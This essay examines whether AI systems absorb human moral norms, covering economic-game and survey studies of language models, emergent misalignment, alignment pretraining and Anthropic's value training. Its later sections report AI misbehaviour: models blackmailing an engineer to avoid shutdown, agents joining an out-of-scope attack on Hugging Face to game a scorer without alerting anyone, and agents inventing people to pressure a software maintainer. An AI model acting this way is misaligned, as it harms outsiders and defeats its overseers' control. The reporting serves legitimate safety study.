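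In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write an AI's resentment line by line. Developers of language models write only the training procedure, not the responses, and they don't need to understand what goes on inside the resulting model. So his premise that an AI has the machinery for kindness only if its makers supply it may still be true, but they could supply it without knowing how it works. Training might instead produce something that only imitates what kind people write.

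Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second view in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, distinguishes the machinery needed to be one person from that needed to predict many people. A model may have to continue a widow's diary in one passage and a torturer's memoir in the next. It needs to predict what each would write, but it doesn't have to share their feelings.

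Predicting text can also require abilities that the writer lacked. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses the example of the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to run the experiment and report what happened, while a model that predicted their results would have to work them out beforehand. Training therefore rewards some abilities that don't come from imitating anyone, and the trained model may not work like a human mind internally.

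Someone could reply that the easiest way to predict kind people might be to develop something that works like kindness. Yudkowsky's account of human sympathy lends this some support. He told Alexander that early humans could already predict others by pretending to be them, and that evolution added some very simple circuits that made people feel what they imagined the other person feeling. If so, a system that predicts people well might seem to need only a small addition to have sympathy. But early humans already felt pain themselves. People wince when they see someone drop a rock on his foot because they know what that feels like, and a language model might predict the wince without having anything comparable.

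One of Barnett's commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. A model's writing can't settle this, because a good enough imitation would read the same. The difference often doesn't matter, since a condolence letter can still comfort someone if a model wrote it by predicting what a kind person would write. It matters more when a system acts on its own for long periods, because other things that training rewarded, such as finishing the task, could override its imitation of a kind person.

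Yudkowsky and Soares grant that human data make human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but they argue in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the book's online material, that this doesn't help much. Their analogy is monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but have no real hope of producing either.

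The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it may help more than that. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, he points out that models learn what honesty and helpfulness are very early in their development. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make people want to maximize their genetic fitness, because until recently they had no concept of it. This exposes a weakness in the comparison with monkeys typing at random, because developers who reward honest answers are at least aiming at something the model already represents, even if they may not succeed.

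### Would the norms last?

Human norms can outlast the conditions in which people learned them, as the Derung harvest rule did, or change when conditions change, as they may have among the resettled Shona. But neither group became vastly more capable than its neighbours.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects GPT-4's good behaviour to carry over to new situations, as one would with a person who behaved well. He grants that GPT-4 might have been lying about its motives, or might have understood morality without caring about it, but he finds these possibilities less plausible. He adds that GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't show that AIs smarter than humans would be easy to align.

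Yudkowsky's side has a reason to expect that an AI could gain knowledge without gaining good values. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry, its results will contain mistakes, so further training tends to correct those beliefs. But bad values may not make it any worse at chemistry, so getting better at most subjects wouldn't correct them, and people would have to notice the problem some other way.

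Flaws in a system's idea of what is good also matter more as the system becomes more capable. Suppose that one plan in every 10,000 is terrible but the system's moral judgment approves it. A person who uses the system to check ten plans will almost certainly never see such an error. A system that searches through a million plans will come across about 100 of them, and if its judgment rates those plans highest, it will choose one. A moral judgment that is good enough for an adviser could therefore be dangerous in a system that searches for the highest-rated plan.

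Carlsmith accepts a version of this worry and concludes that developers should avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power. He argues that such refusals could be safe even if they rested on strange motives, as long as they held in the situations the AI actually met. Image classifiers can likewise be reliable enough to use, although they make mistakes that no human would. He still thinks that relying on alien motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

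Robin Hanson, who had questioned Yudkowsky about the 2008 essay, is much less troubled that AIs will change. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. By that definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like love, laughter, law and liberty, and that those AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

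His conclusion depends heavily on the words "express and value", because it requires AIs to do both. A model that writes a moving poem about friendship expresses friendship but might not value it. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), from a blog about cultural evolution, accuses Hanson of failing to make the basic distinction between passing on DNA and passing on ideas. The two are certainly different. A teacher may pass more ideas to her pupils than to her own children, but few people would call the pupils her descendants.

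In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that AIs now inherit nearly all of our culture that they can. A commenter replied that people rarely care about descendants simply as descendants, and are attached instead to particular people and to humanity. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that descendants have always changed their norms against their ancestors' wishes. He expects AIs to do the same with the norms they inherit, and to win their conflicts with humans. The norms they change might include the one against killing people.

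## Tests of the moral norms that language models have learned

Researchers can test language models with the same games and surveys they use with villagers and students. These tests mainly provide evidence about whether training extracts moral norms from human data. They are weaker evidence about whether those norms guide a system's actions, because a model can give a fair answer without having to act fairly.

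### Models in the ultimatum game

A game for a language model is a short piece of text. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions telling the model that it is a responder and that another player will propose how to divide $100. The model must reply with only the smallest whole-number amount it would accept, and no real money is involved.

A Machiguenga proposer who offered half gave up more than a day's pay, but a model gives up nothing by making the same offer. In House's first study, children from different societies diverged mainly when sharing meant giving something up, so a game without stakes leaves out the condition in which learned norms seem to matter most.

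Some simulations still come close to the human averages. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a simulated society run by language models, in which the average ultimatum offer was 41 percent and responders were much more likely to refuse low offers. When the agents played ten rounds, offers fell from 40 to about 27 percent. The researchers compare these results with human bargaining, where most studies find average offers of 40 to 50 percent. But economists have published such averages for decades, and a model trained on them could reproduce them without any sense of fairness.

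*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes an attempt to separate memory from judgment by testing twelve publicly downloadable models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models' average offers ranged from 20 to 60 percent, close to the range of 25 to 57 percent among the fifteen small-scale societies.

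The resemblance is superficial, because nothing like a way of life explains the differences between the models. Four of them belonged to the Qwen3 family and differed mainly in size. From smallest to largest, they offered 50, 22, 50 and 49 percent. Two of these four were nearly as far apart as the Machiguenga and the whale hunters of Lamalera. Only one of the twelve models came within five points of the human average of 40 percent, and none came that close to the 28 percent that people give on average in the dictator game.

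### Memory or judgment?

Bin Tareaf then changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now refuse any offer below 40. One that merely repeats the familiar human pattern should refuse offers below about a third of the 100 points. Both would refuse 20 and accept 45, but only the first would refuse 37.

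Each model faced a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained for step-by-step reasoning, switched from refusing to accepting at the right amount. It nearly always refused offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. It appears to have applied a memorized human threshold that did not make sense in this game.

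Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Generosity toward the proposer, who presumably gets nothing after a refusal, is an unlikely explanation, because the same model offered only 22 percent when it was the proposer. Bin Tareaf thinks it was not responding to the situation at all. Two other models refused almost every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always gives the responder more points than refusing.

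Despite its success, R1-Distill made the lowest average offer of the twelve models, 20 percent, and responded to the payoffs much as a money-maximizer would. Bin Tareaf treats the result as exploratory because R1-Distill was the only reasoning model and completed only part of the tests.

Bin Tareaf found further signs of memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People often defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. He changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 percent of final rounds, even though cooperating was still more profitable.

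Memory can't explain every oddity. Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the instructions listed the two choices in the opposite order. Someone who thought it was right to cooperate would hardly change her mind because of that. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) describes the same problem in the dictator game and tests models with many neutral rewordings of the instructions, because a single wording could make a model look generous or selfish by accident.

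### What happens after the first round

Models resembled people more at the start of a game than later on. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed close to half their money, which is the human average. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the eleven models contributed more, three kept their contributions steady and one contributed less.

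Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that bases its contribution on what others gave. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of its money, which matched the human decline more closely than ten of the eleven language models did. The program learned nothing from text and has no concern for others, so playing like a person is poor evidence of having a person's motives.

The option to punish low contributors reduced final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. He contrasts this with an experiment in which punishment made people contribute more. But in some of the places Herrmann's team studied, antisocial punishment cancelled out that increase. Bin Tareaf accepts that most of his human figures come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that doesn't match those figures may still resemble people elsewhere.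 He also stresses that his results do not establish how the largest commercial models behave.

### Asking a model to play as a villager

A more direct test is to assign a model to different societies and see whether it plays differently. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) did this in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. For each of six peoples, including the Machiguenga, Aché and Hadza, a program searched the web, collected relevant passages and had a language model turn them into a cultural profile. The researchers then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of that people. GPT-3.5 said yes or no to possible splits of a day's wage, in steps of 10 percent, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times.

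The simulated players differed in roughly the right direction. Those representing the Machiguenga and the Tsimane acted more selfishly than those representing the Aché, though none of the players acted only to maximize their money. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and reported comparable results.

The simulated responders refused more offers than real people do. In the field studies, the Tsimane, Aché and Machiguenga refused almost none. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect these societies' increased contact with markets since then. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have reproduced the pattern in published experiments with students, who often refuse low offers. Either way, the mismatch makes it less likely that the model simply copied each people's published results.

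The model could have inferred the broad differences between groups from the profiles alone. The researchers' summary describes the Machiguenga as cooperating mainly within the family and the Aché as having strong norms of sharing. Anyone who read those descriptions could guess which group would offer more. The profiles also came mostly from Western sources, including Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, so a model could do well by reproducing an outsider's summary.

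Asking for a "representative member" also removes the differences between people in the same society, which made up most of the variation that the field researchers found. A hundred answers from one profile vary because the model picks its words partly at random, not because they represent a hundred villagers with different relatives, debts and opinions.

The researchers propose a better test, in which they would profile a people who have never played these games, record the model's choices, and only then run the games in the field. They began with the Yanomami of the Amazon, among whom they knew of no such experiments. The simulated Yanomami kept more money than the other groups but often refused low offers. No one can say whether that is a good prediction or a stereotype until somebody plays the games with real Yanomami.

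### Measuring how close a model is to a country

Surveys cover far more countries than economic games do. Researchers ask a model the same survey questions that people answered and measure how close its answers are to those from each country. The results depend on which measure they use.

Suppose people in a country give three practices average approval scores of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, while a model gives them 30, 60 and 90. The correlation is perfect because the gaps between the scores are the same. But the model's scores are all 10 points too high, and a distance measure counts that difference. The usual straight-line distance is √(10² + 10² + 10²), or about 17.

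*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports distances for GPT-5 and for DeepSeek V3.1, a model from a Chinese company. When given no instruction about nationality, both models were closest to the United States of the six countries compared. DeepSeek's distance was 52 from the United States and 258 from China, the largest of the six, so where a model is built evidently does not determine whose answers it gives.

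The researchers then told each model to answer as someone from a particular country. In the table below, a lower distance means a closer match, and "nearest" is the one of the six countries that the new answers most resembled.

| Assigned country | GPT-5: distance before → after | GPT-5: nearest | DeepSeek: distance before → after | DeepSeek: nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 → 83 | United States | 52 → 98 | United States |
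| Japan | 255 → 253 | India | 252 → 98 | Japan |
| Iran | 202 → 203 | China | 154 → 126 | India |
| India | 187 → 128 | India | 168 → 81 | Iran |
| France | 205 → 159 | United States | 153 → 209 | United States |
| China | 237 → 181 | India | 258 → 180 | Iran |

Each model ended up nearest to the assigned country in only two of six cases. When told to answer as an Iranian, GPT-5 stayed as far from Iran as before, but its distance from China fell from 237 to 84. DeepSeek moved further from France when told to answer as a French person. Perhaps the models had learned that many countries differ from the United States without learning exactly how each one differs. But the test covers only six countries, and wording the instructions differently might change some answers.

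### Earlier surveys and what has changed since

The question became prominent with *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, who ran the Machiguenga games. They objected to claims that AI had reached "human" performance, since people differ so much around the world. Their comparison used answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries to the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as trust, religion, justice and family.

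Atari and colleagues asked an OpenAI GPT model each survey question 1,000 times. For each country, they calculated the correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers. Across the 49 countries with a separate measure of cultural distance from the United States, this correlation tended to be lower in more distant countries (r = −0.70).

The model was an outlier compared with every country, but it was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Atari's team describe this as a bias towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They think the most likely cause is that such people wrote most of the training text.

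The bias also appeared in a task with no moral content. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard because both are in the same category, or with shampoo because people use them together. WEIRD people tend to pair by category. The model did too, and its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative survey data. All five models gave answers that resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer like someone from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

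*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) tests knowledge of morality more directly, by asking whether models trained mainly on English can infer how people in different countries judge particular actions. One method is to name a country and an action, then check whether the model gives "right" or "wrong" a higher probability as the next word. The researchers compared the results with surveys of moral opinion. The models captured some of the real variation, but did better for Western cultures.

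Further training on global surveys improved the models' estimates of other cultures' norms but worsened their estimates of English-speaking norms. So later training can displace some of what pretraining taught. This complicates all tests of commercial models, because their developers have already trained them to avoid answers the developers consider harmful. An answer that seems Western may have come from the pretraining text, the people who rated the model's answers, or both. When González Bonorino's team gave GPT-3.5 no cultural profile, it played the dictator game more generously than Western people usually do. That might be another effect of post-training, though their experiment cannot show whether it is.

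Newer models are not clearly less biased toward Western norms. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were still closest to the United States in the 2025 comparison. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's judgments on civic and moral questions with two large values surveys, and again found the closest match in WEIRD countries. Better general abilities do not seem to remove the bias by themselves. The bias is still evidence that models learn norms in training, since they had to learn Western answers from somewhere, but they have learned some people's norms much better than others'.

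### Does the language of the question matter?

If a model learns each community's norms from what its members write, then asking in Chinese might produce answers more typical of Chinese culture. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found such an effect in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. GPT's answers in Chinese put more emphasis on relationships with others and on context, while its answers in English were more individualistic and analytic. According to MIT Sloan, the Chinese company Baidu's model ERNIE shifted in the same way.

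This resembles the jukebox comparison from evolutionary psychology, with the language of the prompt determining which track plays. The difference is that people created these norms and the model learned them in training. A model could contain the learned norms of several communities and also respond to a cue, which combines features of transmitted and evoked culture.

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) challenge the finding, arguing that such tendencies are fragile. Other critics have suggested that they could be statistical artifacts. The worry is reasonable because Bin Tareaf's results show that even the order of two choices can drastically change a model's behaviour, and translating a question changes its wording as well as its language.

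*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of the user's country. Some prompts stated the user's country in English, and others stated the same country in the user's own language, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the language. When prompts were in the user's own language, Claude's answers moved further towards collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, and Gemini's moved in the opposite direction. A third model's answers depended on the country the user claimed to come from, whatever the language.

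These opposite effects are hard to explain if each model simply learned what speakers of a language value, because the developers probably trained them on much of the same public text. The models may have learned different associations with foreign languages, or post-training may have led one of them to adapt its answers more to the user's apparent culture. Vicario and colleagues likewise found that their model's moral judgments varied by language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

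*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice from eight models on 600 questions about personal relationships in 12 languages. The models gave different advice when assigned a nationality than when writing in the native language, and the size and direction of the difference varied by language group and text feature. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data and concluded that the ability to use a language does not necessarily bring knowledge of its speakers' values.

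These studies score questionnaire answers and written advice, so their effects can't be compared directly with the variation in ultimatum game offers found in field studies. A useful next test would have language models play the ultimatum game in many languages, repeat it with rewordings that keep the same meaning, and check whether changing the language affects offers more than rewording does.

### Learning altruism by watching people play

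Children learn some norms by watching, and an AI might do the same. Oliveira, Li and colleagues tested this in *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), using a cooking game instead of written text. In an earlier version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), they argued that a universal moral code for AI would be difficult or even impossible to construct because cultures disagree about morality.

In the game, two chefs cook onion soup on separate sides of a kitchen. Each soup earns its chef 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. One chef has to walk much further to fetch onions. The other can pass onions across a small bridge, but doing so leaves less time to cook. The players thought they had a human partner, but a program controlled the other chef.

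The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino group to share more because earlier studies had described Latinos as more collectivist. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The two groups overlapped heavily. The standard deviation, which measures how much players within a group differed, was 0.28 in one group and 0.21 in the other, both more than twice the gap between the averages.

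Experience during the game also affected how much players shared. In the second round, the players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where a randomly chosen half met a partner who gave them onions. When those players returned to the easy side, they shared about twice as many onions as before. Players who had received no help did not significantly change how much they shared.

The researchers trained AI agents on these games by inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the rewards and the system learns behaviour that earns as many of them as possible. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would make it sensible. In outline, a common version works like this:

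1. Record each situation in which people found themselves and what they did.
2. Choose features that might matter to them, such as delivering soup or passing an onion.
3. Guess a reward for each feature, and train an agent to earn as much reward as it can.
4. Compare the agent with the people. If it passes too few onions, increase the reward for passing them and train it again.
5. Repeat until the agent behaves much as the people did.

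Suppose a player could earn 2 points in the time it takes to pass an onion. A player who passes onions whenever the other chef asks acts as if helping were worth more than 2 points, and one who never does acts as if it were worth less. The agent learns an estimate of that value, so it can decide whether to help in a kitchen it has never seen, where an agent that only copied movements might walk into a wall.

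Oliveira and colleagues report that agents acquired the average altruism of the group they learned from, and that this carried over to altered kitchens and to a different task, "Keep or Donate". In that task, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to keep something or give it away, and the researchers measured how often each type of agent donated over 100 episodes of 100 steps each. This transfer is better evidence of learning than success in the original kitchen would be, though the researchers still had to present both tasks in a form where the learned reward for helping could apply.

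Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, expects the method to work at a larger scale with more varied data from a culture. According to the University of Washington's announcement (2025), the method still needs tests with more cultural groups, competing values and more complicated problems. An agent that learns an average also misses disagreement within a group. Some Latino players shared nothing, and the average would misrepresent them as badly as it would the most generous White players.

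The experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument in one respect and weakens it in another. The agents learned how much to help by observing people, so nobody had to write that amount into them. But the designers built the system that turns observations into rewards and then acts to obtain them. The basic method is also quite general and not specific to kindness, so it could have taught an agent to hide other players' onions if the players had enjoyed doing that.

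Behaviour alone can also mislead the learner about why people help. A chef may pass onions across a bridge because she cares about the other chef's score, or because she likes using the bridge. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that observers can reliably separate altruism from an agent's other rewards by placing the agent in different groups. A chef who keeps passing onions to someone who has no use for them probably isn't doing it for that person's sake. Designers can then produce behaviour with any level of altruism, including levels that nobody in the original data displayed.

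## Whether learned norms govern what AI systems do

The agents in the onion-soup game learned to help about as much as the people they had watched, but nobody then tried to train them to stop helping or gave them a strong reason to stop. People find out how much a norm matters to someone when following it gets in the way of something else. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position by training it on material that conflicts with its norms, or by giving it a task it can't finish honestly.

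### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known training experiment in 2025, and in *Nature* the following year. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model further training on a narrow task. The training data was 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the rate of such answers as about 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

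Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the aims or values its developers meant it to have. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice also causes it. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, it was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers about health, law and mathematics had similar effects, while training on correct answers on the same subjects did not.

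Wang's team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. This model became misaligned too, although the reward was only a number and contained no malicious text to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

To find out how training on bad car advice could lead GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery, the researchers looked inside the model for patterns of activity that had grown stronger during the narrow training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they artificially strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became malicious, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models became less malicious. They suspect that the model already had a representation of such characters and that the narrow training made it more active.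 A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including cruel ones, may need little further training to write like the cruel ones.

Reversing the change may not take much training either. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 200 harmless training examples. If so little training can change the model in both directions, its original decency and its later malice can't have been very firmly established.

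However, the repair may be less complete than it looks. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless follow-up training and two other remedies hid the misalignment from general tests but didn't remove it for prompts that resembled the bad training material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the remedies did make misalignment rarer on those prompts. A model in this state is a little like the child who learned not to get caught stealing, but its behaviour depends on the subject being discussed rather than on whether anyone is watching.

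Emergent misalignment doesn't happen every time. According to the same paper, Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 models with publicly available weights and found a consistent effect in only two. The measured rate also depends on which answers researchers count as misaligned. Typically another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. If four answers out of ten score 25, 28, 32 and 38 and the rest score above 50, the misalignment rate is 20 percent with a cut-off of 30 but 40 percent with a cut-off of 40.

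Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 sets of material, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in different ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, while its score on an honesty test fell only from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. So the idea of a single switch between a good and an evil character is too simple, and researchers still disagree about what causes the misbehaviour. Some think the model infers a bad intention from the training material, and others think the training process finds a general change more easily than a narrow one.

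### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining data include many stories about AI systems that lie, escape or seize power. A model that learns from these stories how AIs behave might behave the same way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 percent of each model's training data.

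The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in only some of the questions, so that the researchers could see whether the effect would spread to the rest.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, where documents covered similar situations | Bad choices, other questions |
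|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples the AI considers the wrong action and explains why it rejects that action, while a model that has read almost nothing about AI may not know what the temptation is. This supports the earlier suspicion that removing cruelty from the training data would make a model less able to recognise cruelty.

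All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

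The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training. The final rate was then 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were added throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment that puts a character with specified values into pretraining. The paper's reasoning is that pretraining covers a far wider range of situations than post-training.

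Norms learned from text can survive a lot of later training. But when Tice's team gave their models the kind of narrow bad training that Betley had used, earlier training on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect them from emergent misalignment. How long a norm lasts seems to depend on whether later training works against it. In Tice's experiment, post-training mostly worked in the same direction as the good examples.

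In this test, the models only had to pick an action from a list, because at 6.9 billion parameters each they were too weak for realistic tasks. The questions also covered only part of morality, namely loyalty to developers, deception and power-seeking.

### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how well various ways of teaching these values worked. The results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov's team say that other laboratories need to try to replicate them.

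The work began with results from a fictional scenario in which an AI with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models and models from other companies sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer. One model wrote in its reasoning that using the affair might count as blackmail but that its goal was too important, and went ahead.

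Kutasov's team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three such scenarios only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained why the tempting action was wrong reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked as well with far less text, although they never showed an AI resisting temptation.

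They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than 22 percent because this experiment used a different model and only the blackmail scenario. In a further experiment, the improvement persisted after later training by reward.

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without internalizing it. They take it as a sign that the documents did more than improve recitation that models which remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is reasonable evidence that the text affected behaviour, though it can't show that the models valued anything for its own sake. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they themselves believed, as if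 the values belonged to a character they hadn't fully become. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which wouldn't be expected if the model held the values as its own.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail one and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests and similar ones. Kutasov's team stress that this doesn't guarantee safety, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

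### Agents that knew the task was out of bounds

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents could hack software. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by running programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents shared messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

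*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines why the agents took part in the attack. METR had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most agents seem to have hoped the attack would reveal how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. AI tools found reasons of this sort for 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, but the investigators did not have time to check that count closely.

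Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their behaviour. Some asked whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that it was out of scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None alerted a human. A search of all the records found at most six agents that considered doing so. Their reasons for not reporting included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to do it.

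The agents treated each other much better. They apologised for false alarms, often waited when another agent asked them to, and sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would help the others. METR noticed no free-riding. Agents like these would have looked cooperative in a public goods game. Curry's survey of 60 societies counted a rule against stealing from one's own group as respect for property. A group that followed only that rule might behave much as these agents did.

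The agents might have learned this team spirit from human writing or from rewards. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary of the report that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. He also says that most of the attackers ran on an unreleased OpenAI model known for its persistence, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

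The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

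Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably had that training.

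### Did they lack the norm, or override it?

Such behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The system might not have learned the relevant norm. It might know the norm but misjudge the situation, for example by mistaking real people for characters in a test. Or it might understand both and pursue its goal anyway, because training rewarded reaching goals more strongly than following the norm.

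The Hugging Face attack fits the last explanation best, since many agents called it out of bounds and carried on. Their written reasoning may not fully explain their actions, but they probably couldn't have written those passages without having learned something about the norm. METR's records can't show whether training had rewarded similar conduct. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need access to the training data and would benefit from retraining models with parts of that data removed.

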